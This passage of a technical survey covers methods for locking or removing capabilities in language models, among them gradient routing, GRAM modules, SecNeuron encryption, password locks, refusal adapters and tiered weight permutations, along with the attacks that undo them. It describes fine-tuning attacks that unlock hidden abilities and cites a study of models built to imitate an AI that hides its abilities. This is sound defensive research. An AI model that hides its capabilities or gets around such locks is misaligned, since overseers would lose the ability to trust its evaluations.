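Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to use imperfect labels without discarding any data. In ordinary training, every document changes every weight. Gradient routing divides the network into regions and decides for each document which regions may change. In its simplest form, the update to the weights θᵣ of region *r* after document *d* is

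θᵣ ← θᵣ − η · *m*ᵣ(*d*) · ∇L(*d*)

where ∇L(*d*) is the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, η is the learning rate and *m*ᵣ(*d*) is 1 if the document may change the region and 0 if it may not. If only one region learns from virology papers, deleting it should remove most of the model's virology.

The method also catches related material that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a model in which only the word "California" was tied to one number in the model's activations. After training, that number also responded to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once part of the network is useful for a topic, it also helps predict similar text. This reduces the error on that text, so training does less to teach the same thing to the rest of the network.

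Their test on virology was small but encouraging. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than those of virology papers. Brief retraining on web text repaired most of that damage. After further training on two virology documents, the model's loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

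Shilov and colleagues refined the method and tried it on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those parts. For some clearly unrelated articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. All other articles trained the whole network. After they deleted the reserved parts, an attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the model's knowledge of biology, the same number as for a model trained on data from which a strict filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The routed model retained more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects, but its training was 5 to 6% less efficient.

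A separate test, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, measured how much a model learns from text that the labels miss. One model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after deletion it retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

### A core and one module per subject

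Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Two of the researchers had also worked on Shilov and colleagues' study, so it is not a fully independent replication. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is

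output = *E*_core(*x*) + Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *E*_core is the ordinary feed-forward layer, *E*ᵢ is the module for subject *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core of the model also includes everything the subjects share, such as the attention layers. For their main experiment, Roland and colleagues used the following rules, with virology as the example:

| Training batch | Parts switched on | Parts that change |
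|---|---|---|
| General text, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
| General text, 20% of the time | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Virology, half the time | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology, half the time | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

General text sometimes passes through a random module so that the core works equally well with modules on or off. Half of the virology batches still change the core. This lets the core learn useful general things from virology papers, but it also means that GRAM does not strictly confine virology to its module, and only a test can show how much has leaked into the core. Before release, the developer deletes the virology module.

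### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure what a model has lost by comparing it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to reach the other model's loss on a subject. To calculate it, they fit a curve to the ordinary model's loss after *s* training steps:

L(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

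They then solve for the step at which the curve reaches the other model's loss, and divide that step by the one at which the curve reaches the ordinary model's final loss.

Suppose, for instance, that an ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps and finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology papers, and that its curve has *s*₀ = 0 and α = 0.1. A second model, without its virology module, has a loss of 2.63. The ordinary model passed that level at step

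20,000 × (2.50 / 2.63)^(1/0.1) ≈ 12,000

so the compute ratio is 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.60. A loss of 2.54 would give 0.85. Small differences in loss thus correspond to large differences in training, which is the reason for using the ratio.

Even a perfectly filtered model has a ratio well above zero, because other text teaches it the plain English and general science in a virology paper. A ratio of 0.60 therefore does not mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology. The right comparison for a GRAM model without the module is a filtered model.

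### Results and recovery

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, against 16 billion tokens of general text. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with four alternatives. The first was filtering, with a separate model for each permitted subject. The second and third started with a model trained on general text, then taught it each subject through a LoRA adapter or by fine-tuning a full copy of the model. The fourth was the unlearning method MaxEnt. GRAM, the adapters and the fine-tuned copies all came close to filtering on both the knowledge they kept and the knowledge they removed.

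To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens in total. They went through the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. GRAM held up about as well as filtering and the adapters, while the training reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. An earlier test with a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories, where the model had to lose topics such as alien encounters, shows the same pattern in numbers:

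| Method | Compute ratio, general stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered model never saw the removed topics, so its rise of 0.09 is what an attacker gains by teaching them from scratch. GRAM's score rose by the same amount, which suggests that deleting the module left very little of that knowledge to recover. MaxEnt's score rose by 0.14 and ended almost level with the ordinary model's. The adapters' lower scores partly reflect a weaker model, since they were also worse on general stories.

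GRAM's clearest advantage appears when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the adapters had to treat the unlabelled documents as general text, and both had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects. GRAM, which trained all its parts on the unlabelled documents, reached 0.60, though it retained slightly less general knowledge (0.96, against 0.99 for filtering). The researchers credit absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results. The scores were measured before any recovery training, so they don't show how long the advantage would last under attack.

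The half-million-token recovery test represents what Roland and colleagues call a limited adversary. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with nearly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues expect a larger training budget to partly restore the removed subjects, as it would in a filtered model, but they did not measure how GRAM compares with that much training.

The same caution applies to their results on scale. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else, and GRAM gave similar results. Recovery training also became less effective as models grew. But the training data grew too, while the recovery text stayed at half a million tokens. That was about a fifth of the text on a subject that the smallest ordinary model had trained on, and about 0.2% for the largest.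 An attacker who faces a larger model would presumably use more data. The results for the two largest sizes also come from a single training run each.

### Withholding a module

A developer can delete modules from the model it publishes and keep the complete version on its own servers for approved users. Both versions come from a single training run. With four modules, the developer can serve 16 combinations of subjects. In the 800-million-parameter models, several modules worked together without loss, whereas LoRA adapters interfered with one another. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination, and even the five that Roland and colleagues compared took five times as much computation as GRAM.

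This is a form of access control, like encryption, but the public never receives the withheld knowledge. An attacker with the published file would have to retrain the model to restore it. Approved users depend on the developer's servers unless the developer trusts them with a copy of the module. A developer that plans one public model and no restricted version gains less from GRAM. It could filter its data at about the same cost, and would prefer routing mainly if its labels were unreliable.

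Some abilities may be impossible to separate. General biology includes much of what a weapons maker needs, and Cloud and colleagues accept that removing an ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. Routing can at best reduce that harm. Roland and colleagues also don't know what happens when a developer turns a GRAM model into an assistant. Instruction tuning and training on human feedback change the whole network after pretraining, and could either strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. The Deep Ignorance models had no instruction tuning either, so the main recovery results for both methods come from models that still lack a standard step before release.

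## The case for encrypting neurons

A developer that withholds a module has to run the full model for its approved users or trust them with an unprotected copy. Encryption can let those users use the permitted abilities on their own machines. SecNeuron, which Wang and colleagues proposed in June 2025, does this with one encrypted file for everyone and a small key for each user.

The main attraction of encrypting neurons is that it destroys no knowledge. Decryption restores the original weights exactly, so a user with full permission loses no accuracy. Unlearning can't offer this, because it also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users such as virologists. The same encrypted file can also serve people with different needs, such as hospitals and families that want to limit social content for children.

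Wang and colleagues aim to keep the partially decrypted model's next-token accuracy within a small margin of the original model's on each permitted task, and below a limit, δ, on each locked task. The developer can set a lower δ for more sensitive abilities.

### Choosing the neurons

The developer runs sample texts for each task through the model and records how active each feed-forward neuron is. The importance I(*t*,*n*) of neuron *n* for task *t* is its average absolute activation on that task's texts. SecNeuron takes this measure from selective pruning, an unlearning method that deletes neurons. *Dissecting Language Models* compared the measure with three alternatives, such as how often a neuron is active, and found it the most reliable.

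A very active neuron may be just as active on other tasks, so SecNeuron subtracts a penalty:

S(*t*,*n*) = I(*t*,*n*) − λ · max I(*t′*,*n*)

The maximum is the neuron's highest importance for any other task on the developer's list, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there are two tasks, Code and Health, and λ is 0.5. Three invented neurons would then score as follows:

| Neuron | Importance for Code | Importance for Health | Code score | Health score |
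|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.25 | 0.65 |

A developer who ranked neurons by activation alone would lock neuron B first to disable programming, although B is almost as active on medical tasks. With the penalty, A ranks first. For each task, the developer selects neurons from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share τ of the total score. In the example, a low τ selects only A for Code and only C for Health, while a higher τ adds B to both sets. Wang and colleagues found that ranking by S gave a better trade-off between disabling one task and preserving another than ranking by activation did.

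Some evidence supports concentrating on feed-forward neurons. *Dissecting Language Models* measured how much more accuracy fell on code than on general text as neurons were deleted. In OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, the largest difference was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for neurons in the attention layers. But the advantage depends on the model, and in Pythia-1.4B the two differences were practically equal.

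Activation is a rough guide to what a neuron contributes, because a neuron can be active on a task and still make the answer worse. Li (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, models helpful and harmful neurons together and reports better results than existing methods on four language tasks. A developer could use such a method in SecNeuron, since the encryption works with any ranking. SecNeuron also ranks neurons only once, on the intact model, and choosing them in stages might improve it. Selective pruning worked slightly better when it recalculated the ranking after each round of deletions, perhaps because other neurons can take over from the deleted ones.

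### Neurons that several tasks share

If the developer selects neuron B for both Code and Health, it needs a rule for who may decrypt that neuron. SecNeuron first splits the selected neurons into non-overlapping groups: Code only, Health only, and both. Neurons not selected for any task form another group. Each group has its own AES key. Five tasks produce up to 31 combinations, so the developer needs at most 32 keys, including one for the unselected neurons.

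The shared group is decrypted for anyone who has permission for Code or Health. If it required both permissions, a hospital without access to Code would lose neuron B, and its medical answers would get worse. But under this rule the hospital also receives some of the neurons the model uses for programming. Only the neurons used for Code alone stay encrypted, so encrypting them has to be enough to disable programming. A developer can change who has access to each task, but not the rule for shared neurons.

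Decrypting the unselected neurons requires at least one permission, so someone without any keys can't use the file as a general-purpose model. In the experiments, users without keys had 0% accuracy on every task.

### Encrypting the weights

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that protects most web traffic. It turns a 128-bit block into another 128-bit block, and only someone with the same key can reverse this. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Dworkin, Sonmez Turan and Mouha, 2023) specifies keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and even 128 bits give too many for anyone to try them all.

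A neuron's weights fill many blocks, so SecNeuron uses AES in counter mode, a standard method for longer data. The program gives each block a counter value, encrypts that value with AES, and uses the result to mask the weights. If *P* is a block of weights, *c* its counter value and *E*ₖ the AES operation with key *k*, the ciphertext is

*C* = *P* ⊕ *E*ₖ(*c*)

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same mask a second time cancels it and returns *P*. Each block depends only on its own counter value, so a user can decrypt one neuron without decrypting the others.

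Counter mode is safe only if no counter value occurs twice under the same key. Mouha and Dworkin (2023), in *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, written for the US standards agency NIST, explain that if two blocks share a counter value, someone who knows the contents of one can work out the other. SecNeuron as written needs correcting because it starts the counter for neuron *n* at *n* and counts upwards, so neighbouring neurons in the same group reuse each other's counter values.

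The key length is also inconsistent. The pseudocode generates 64-bit AES keys, which the standard does not allow, while the security analysis is based on an attacker having to search 2¹²⁸ possibilities. This is probably a slip, but if an implementation used only 64 random bits, the search would be about 18 billion billion times shorter.

Counter mode doesn't detect changes to the file either. Mouha and Dworkin warn that an attacker can flip chosen bits of the decrypted data by flipping the same bits of the ciphertext. Someone hosting a copy of the model could alter it this way, so the developer should also publish a digital signature that lets users check their download.

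### Locking the keys

Each user now needs the right set of AES keys. SecNeuron hands them out through ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption, in which the ciphertext itself carries a condition on who may open it. It works as follows:

1. The developer creates a public key, which anyone may see, and a master key, which it keeps secret.
2. For each group of neurons, the developer picks a random value and derives an AES key from it. It then encrypts the value with the public key and attaches a condition, such as "Institution = Hospital and Licence = True".
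3. The developer checks each user's attributes and uses the master key to make a personal key that matches them.
4. The personal key opens every ciphertext whose condition the user's attributes satisfy. From each opened value, the user's software derives the AES key for that group.

The condition for shared neurons joins the tasks' requirements with "or". If Health requires a licensed hospital and Code requires a software company, either kind of user can open the neurons that both tasks use.

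Two people can't combine their personal keys to satisfy a condition that neither meets alone, because each key contains its own random number and parts of one key don't work with parts of the other. For example, if a condition requires both a medical license and a job at a particular hospital, an unlicensed employee of that hospital and a licensed doctor who works elsewhere can't meet it together.

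Attribute-based encryption is much slower than AES, so SecNeuron uses it only to encrypt the values from which it derives the AES keys. In a test with OPT-6.7B and five tasks, this step took 0.12 seconds and added 8.9 kilobytes to a 6.4-gigabyte file.

### Decrypting and pruning

After decrypting the AES keys, the user's software has to match them to neurons. The developer can supply a list of which key goes with each neuron, which takes up about 513 kilobytes for OPT-6.7B. The software then decrypts the permitted neurons and leaves the rest encrypted.

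Without the list, the software tries every available key on every neuron and checks whether the result looks like trained weights. When weights are stored as floating-point numbers, a wrong key scrambles their exponents and makes some of them extremely large. The largest incoming weight of a correctly decrypted OPT neuron was between 0.01 and 0.17, whereas wrongly decrypted neurons contained values up to infinity. Weights stored as 8-bit integers always lie between −128 and 127, so the software instead checks how the values are distributed, because encrypted bytes are spread evenly, unlike trained weights. Wang and colleagues report that these checks identified every neuron correctly in all the models they tested.

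The software then prunes the neurons it could not decrypt, because their scrambled weights would disrupt the permitted tasks. Locking a single task removes about 12% of the feed-forward neurons, which also saves some graphics memory.

Most of the time goes to processing the weights, not managing permissions. Encrypting OPT-6.7B took 137 seconds on ordinary processors, about as long as without a permission system. Decryption took 45 seconds with the list and 167 seconds without it. At the same encryption rate, a model with a trillion weights would take five to six hours to encrypt, but the developer only has to do this once.

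The developer granted a new permission by making a personal key in 0.006 seconds and sending 694 bytes, instead of another 6.4 gigabytes. The user's machine still has to decrypt the newly permitted neurons. Withdrawing a permission is harder, because a new key doesn't delete weights the user has already decrypted.

### What the theorems cover

Wang and colleagues prove that SecNeuron's ciphertext is secure if both underlying ciphers, AES in counter mode and attribute-based encryption, are secure. Their standard is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), which cryptographers define as a guessing game. An attacker submits pairs of texts and receives encryptions of either the left text in every pair or the right text in every pair. The cipher passes if the attacker can't do noticeably better than chance at guessing which. Wang and colleagues argue that anyone who could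 win this game against SecNeuron could also win it against one of the two underlying ciphers.

This theorem concerns the weights that a user cannot decrypt. It does not cover what someone might infer from the weights they can decrypt, or whether they could train replacements for the missing neurons. Similarly, the figure of 2¹²⁸ is the work needed to find a key and recover the original weights. Wang and colleagues present it as the work needed to recover a locked task, but an attacker may be able to restore the ability without the original weights.

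Another theorem covers collusion. Suppose a user with permission for Code and another with permission for Story try to unlock Health together. The attribute-based encryption stops them from combining their personal keys, and because the developer chose each AES key at random, the AES keys they have reveal nothing about the others. But together they can decrypt all the neurons that Health shares with Code or Story, so the proof must also show that keeping the remaining Health neurons encrypted is enough to disable the task.

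For this step, the theorem assumes what Wang and colleagues call the Task Controllability Principle. Among the neurons selected for each task *t*, there has to be a set S′ₜ with two properties:

- S′ₜ does not overlap with the corresponding set for any other task.
- Removing S′ₜ pushes the model's accuracy on *t* below the limit δₜ.

As written, this condition is too weak for the proof. It prevents Health's set from overlapping with Code's corresponding set, but not with the other neurons that the developer selected for Code. In the earlier example, Health's set could be neuron B and Code's could be neuron A. The two sets don't overlap, yet anyone with permission for Code can decrypt B. The proof works if Health's set must exclude every neuron selected for any other task, and the surrounding text suggests that this is what Wang and colleagues meant.

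Even with that repair, the theorem doesn't show that a given model meets the condition, so the developer has to find suitable neurons and test what happens without them. Wang and colleagues say they could readily find such sets in large models, each with about 15% of the neurons for each task.

The remaining theorem limits how many tasks a developer can control. Let Cₜ be the smallest set of neurons whose removal disables task *t*, and let |M| be the number of neurons in the model. Then

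Σₜ |Cₜ| ≤ |M|

Each task needs its own separate set of neurons, and together these sets can't contain more neurons than the model has. If every task needed at least 15%, for instance, a developer could control no more than six tasks. Staying within this limit doesn't guarantee that tasks can be locked separately. Two tasks might depend on exactly the same 10% of neurons, which adds up to only 20%, but the developer couldn't lock one without locking the other.

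### Accuracy on permitted and locked tasks

In their summary, Wang and colleagues report accuracy below 25% on locked tasks and a loss of no more than 2% on permitted ones. Their most informative test used five tasks and several combinations of permissions on OPT-6.7B and Google's Gemma-2-27B. The table shows next-token accuracy, with locked tasks in bold.

| Model | Locked tasks | Health | Email | Code | Math | Story |
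|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | None | 47.2% | 60.7% | 71.7% | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | Health | **25.7%** | 60.6% | 71.4% | 65.5% | 55.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | Story | 46.7% | 59.6% | 71.1% | 65.8% | **21.9%** |
| OPT-6.7B | Email, Code | 46.3% | **28.9%** | **25.0%** | 62.1% | 55.3% |
| OPT-6.7B | Email, Code, Story | 45.6% | **28.0%** | **24.8%** | 62.2% | **23.5%** |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 54.0% | 63.0% | 82.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
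| Gemma-2-27B | Health | **28.5%** | 63.2% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Code | **27.8%** | 60.0% | **50.8%** | 85.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Math | **27.0%** | 60.6% | 78.2% | **47.0%** | 59.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Email, Code | **21.6%** | **29.4%** | **36.7%** | 82.7% | 56.0% |

The method does separate locked tasks from permitted ones. When Email and Code are locked in OPT, accuracy on Code falls by almost two thirds, while accuracy on Story falls by less than one point. But the results are weaker than the summary suggests. Only four of the 15 locked scores are below 25%, and Gemma still predicts between 37% and 51% of code tokens correctly when Code is locked. Accuracy on permitted tasks falls by more than two points in seven of 25 cases, and the largest drop is 4.1 points.

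Gemma's accuracy on Code was 50.8% with Health and Code locked, and 36.7% with Email locked as well. Much of the difference is probably due to the rule for shared neurons, which lets a user with permission for Email decrypt the neurons that Email shares with Code. If so, the lock on Code is weakest for users who already have permission for most other tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the high locked scores on Code to the model's high starting point, and argue that Gemma can no longer write useful programs at these scores. This is plausible because much of a program is brackets, indentation and repeated names. A 25% limit also means different things for different tasks, since Gemma scores 50.8% on locked Code, close to its 54.0% on Health with nothing locked. Wang and colleagues compare the locked models with the unlocked originals, but the best comparison would be a similar model that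 had never learned to program.

Better settings might improve these figures. Wang and colleagues used the same τ for all five tasks in this test, but suggest raising it to lock more neurons for sensitive tasks such as Code. So far they choose these values by trial and error. They also found that the method worked better in models with more neurons. The largest model they tested had about 30 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published a revised version of SecNeuron or repeated the experiments since June 2025.

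The method also worked on images. In a vision model whose tasks were four groups of objects, locking the Food group reduced accuracy on that group from 82.0% to 16.8%, while accuracy on each of the other three fell by about one percentage point or less. This agrees with *Dissecting Language Models*, which earlier found that the ability to recognise birds was easy to separate from the ability to recognise other things.

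### Malicious code and personal data

Wang and colleagues also ran a test closer to real misuse, using a collection of malicious programs. With Code locked, next-token accuracy on these programs fell from 59% to 15%, a larger relative drop than for ordinary code in Gemma. The test measured how well the model predicted existing programs, but not whether it could write a new one that worked.

They also gave Gemma-2-27B a prompt that someone might use to create ransomware. The original model wrote code that met the request. With Code locked and Math permitted, the model produced nothing meaningful in response to the prompt but could still answer a math question. One prompt can't show how often the lock would fail, and the user in this example didn't try to repair the model.

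Locking a task can also protect private information in its training data. Wang and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B with a collection of emails and an existing attack that tries to reconstruct personal details. With Email locked and Story permitted, the attack's success rate fell from about 30% to below 5%. They also tried to detect whether a collection of scientific papers had been part of the training data, and with that subject locked, they did no better than guessing. These results are useful to a company that trains a model on confidential records, but they are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. Reconstructing a name requires an exact detail, whereas someone planning an attack may be able to use an approximate answer.

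### Broad tasks and narrow misuse

The tasks in these experiments are whole fields, such as Code and Health, while the abilities that worry developers are much narrower. Writing an exploit is a small part of programming, and work on a dangerous pathogen is a small part of biology. A developer using SecNeuron to stop people from writing malware would have to lock all programming. The developer could then either publish a model that most people cannot use to program, or give the Code key to ordinary programmers, all of whom could also use it to write malware.

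Wang and colleagues designed the system for tasks from different fields and see little practical use in finer divisions. They recommend treating Python and Java, for example, as one task. This is sensible, since few developers would want to permit one language and forbid the other. Separating defensive from offensive security would be far more valuable, but it may be as hard as separating Python from Java.

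Selective pruning gives some idea of how hard it is to separate abilities by neuron. In the largest OPT model that *Dissecting Language Models* tested, reducing accuracy on code by 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. When the drop on general text was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than programming was from general text. SecNeuron's penalty and its rule for shared neurons should reduce such damage, but neither helps much if two abilities use nearly all the same neurons.

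In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) go further and call isolating neurons impractical because specialised knowledge is so entangled with general abilities. They did not test SecNeuron, however, and its results on broad tasks show that some separation is possible. Wang and colleagues claim only that each task has enough neurons of its own that encrypting them disables it, not that every neuron belongs to one task.

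Zhang and colleagues also count neuron encryption among the methods whose overhead grows with the number of user roles. This objection is less convincing, because a new role in SecNeuron needs only another small key. New tasks are more of a problem, since each new task needs its own neurons and can double the number of neuron groups.

Their alternative is to adjust a model's activations while it answers, pushing them towards the pattern typical of the user's permitted subjects. In tests on questions from five company departments, this cut the success rate of attacks in which users pretended to have another role from about 90% to 9%. But it works only if users can't change the model or the software around it. Anyone who downloaded the weights could leave the adjustment out, so the method can't replace encryption for open-weight models.

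Another difficulty is that SecNeuron's penalty only protects tasks the developer has listed. Suppose a hospital has permission for Health but also uses the model for translation, which isn't on the list. If some neurons that matter for translation are also especially active on code, the developer would lock them with Code, and the hospital would lose them. The five-task test doesn't show how common such losses are, because it has no measure of general knowledge such as MMLU. Listing more tasks would protect more abilities, but it would weaken the lock by leaving fewer neurons that serve Code alone.

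A developer that trains its own model could try to create the separation during pretraining, as GRAM does with its modules. SecNeuron works on the neurons of a finished model, so companies that cannot afford pretraining can use it, but it can only use the separation that the model already has.

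## Other ways to lock abilities behind a key

In SecNeuron, a key decrypts some of the model's weights. In other designs, the key is a password in the prompt, a signal that determines which extra weights a server loads, or a secret way of rearranging weights that everyone already has. These locks differ most in how well they work against someone who controls the prompt, the software and the weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does.

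### Passwords in the prompt

A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to imitate an AI system that hides its abilities, then tried to bring those abilities out. They were testing evaluation methods rather than proposing a safeguard, but a developer who protected a published model with a password would face the same attacks.

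The researchers fine-tuned each model to give good answers to questions that included the password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers to questions that didn't. For instance, a programming model with seven billion parameters learned to write code like a model with one billion unless the prompt included the password.

Further fine-tuning opened these locks without the password. On programming and maths, training many times on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, because its multiple-choice answers contain much less information. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, often worked without any good answers to show the model. It was less reliable than training on good answers, and made little progress on maths when the locked model's own attempts were very poor.

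Unlocking one ability also tended to unlock others, even when each had its own password. A developer therefore couldn't safely sell a separate password for each subject, because a customer could use examples from one subject to unlock the others.

This is probably because a password lock, like refusal training, leaves the ability intact. Building the lock in from the start helped a little. In an experiment with very small models, those that learned the task and the lock together took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned the lock afterwards, but they could still be unlocked.

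Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a password as a safeguard in *SudoLM*. Their key is a string of ten random tokens that authorised users put in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's question. They train the model on a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. For medical questions with the key, the preferred answer is helpful and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the two are swapped.

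The resulting model based on Llama-3-8B answered or refused correctly in 99.8% of cases. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for a model with ordinary medical fine-tuning, and its MMLU score was only 1.3 points below the original model's. It refused medical questions with all 30 wrong keys that Liu and colleagues tried, ten at each of three lengths.

Someone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, which is a greater danger than guessing the key. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack. Guessing is hard because even with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible keys, more than for 128-bit AES.

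*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) moves part of the lock inside the model. If the prompt lacks the right key, the method scrambles the model's activations with secret transforms, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. These transforms run as hooks, pieces of code attached to the model's layers, so the lock depends partly on software that anyone who downloads the model could inspect and change.

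### Adapters that refuse or reveal

A company that runs its own model can check who a user is, so it doesn't need a password that customers might share. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes such a system for chatbot companies that want to sell features like maths or programming separately. For each feature a customer has not paid for, the server attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse questions on that subject.

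They trained the adapters to withstand attempts to get round the refusal. For each question, the training looks for a small disturbance of the model's activations that would make it answer, then teaches the adapter to refuse in spite of it. Combining several adapters caused a different problem: the merged model refused almost everything, sometimes just repeating "sorry". He and colleagues therefore limit the strength of the combined adapter in each layer:

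Δ*W* ← Δ*W* · min(1, τ · maxᵢ ‖Δ*W*ᵢ‖ / ‖Δ*W*‖)

Here, Δ*W*ᵢ is the change that adapter *i* makes to the layer's weights, Δ*W* is the sum of these changes, and ‖Δ*W*‖ is the greatest length that Δ*W* can give a vector of length one. With τ at 0.8, for example, the combination can be at most 80% as strong as the strongest single adapter.

The models then refused every ordinary question on the locked subjects, and their scores on other subjects fell by at most seven points. The best prompt-based attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% against password-locked models. But the original model under the adapters still has the locked abilities. He and colleagues assume that customers see only the model's replies, and acknowledge that people with access to the weights have reopened similar locks by fine-tuning. If a developer merged the adapters into a model and published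 it, they would be releasing another model that has the ability but refuses to use it.

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an unrelated system, also called LOCKET, that protects personal information in an organisation's records. The system uses one adapter trained on the full records and another trained on a version with the personal details removed. The key is a special token at the start of the prompt. A small network reads the model's internal state at that token, then loads the first adapter if the key is valid or the second if not. Because the model processes text from left to right, nothing later in the prompt can affect this choice.

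In one test, an attacker tried to fill a gap in a court judgment by picking the right name from 50 candidates. Using Qwen3-8B, the attacker succeeded 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it, compared with 2% for random guessing. If a key leaks, the organisation can replace it and retrain the small network without retraining either adapter.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy also assume that the attacker has no access to the adapters. Anyone who had all the files could load the revealing adapter directly and ignore the key. Unlike in He and colleagues' system, the private information is in an adapter rather than the original model. The organisation could publish everything except that adapter, much as a developer can withhold a GRAM module.

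### A secret arrangement of the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* describes Tiered Language Models (TLMs). As released, a TLM works as an ordinary model. Its key is a list of swaps, rather than a password in the prompt or a withheld adapter. Each swap exchanges an attention head or a neuron with one in another layer, and together the swaps affect about 5% of the weights. The rearranged network computes something different, although every weight keeps its value.

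The developer has to choose the key before pretraining and train both arrangements together, because the method doesn't work on a finished model. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%.

During pretraining, both arrangements learn from the same public text. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement's errors, and all other weights learn equally from both:

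update to swappable weights ∝ −∇L_keyed

update to other weights ∝ −(½ ∇L_public + ½ ∇L_keyed)

The public arrangement also contains the swappable weights, but training doesn't adjust them to reduce its errors, so it learns to rely on the other 95% of the weights. The developer can later change the swappable weights with less effect on the public model.

The next stage adds the private ability. The developer freezes the other weights and trains the swappable ones on private data, using the keyed arrangement. The training minimises

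L = L_private + β · KL(*P*_before ‖ *P*_after)

where *P*_before and *P*_after are the public arrangement's predictions on public text before and after the change. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that discourages unwanted changes, in this case to the public model. A smaller β lets the keyed model learn more but allows the public one to drift further. The main experiments used β = 0.1.

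The method therefore locks only what the model learns in this last stage. Both arrangements learn whatever is in the public pretraining text, so a developer who wanted to lock dangerous biology would first have to filter it out of that text.

### Keys, costs and separation

The researchers trained TLMs with 180 million and 650 million parameters. They estimate that the keys would take up 5.85 and 12.71 kibibytes (units of 1,024 bytes) with the most compact encoding. An adapter that gave the smaller model similar performance on private text would be about 560 times as large as that model's key.

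Running both arrangements at every pretraining step roughly doubles the computation. But the keyed arrangement did almost as well when it trained on only every 20th step, which adds about 5%. The public model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same loss.

The two arrangements separated cleanly in three tests:

- **Spanish.** After private training on four billion tokens, the 650-million-parameter model had become much better at predicting Spanish with the key, and had not improved without it. Its English stayed about the same in both arrangements.
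- **Following instructions.** With the key, the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, rose from about 50% to over 85%. Without the key, it fell to about 15%.
- **Invented biographies.** The smaller model memorised the age, profession, hobby and salary of 400 fictional people. It recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

A developer can also use several keys. In a three-level version, the first key unlocked German, the first two together added Turkish, and all three added Spanish. Learning each new language had almost no effect on the public model.

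### Attacks on the arrangement

The researchers used the biographies to test whether an attacker could extract locked information. They fine-tuned all the weights of the public arrangement on half of the biographies, then asked about the other half. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary model and with a TLM that had not yet received its private training. Neither had previously been trained on any of the biographies.

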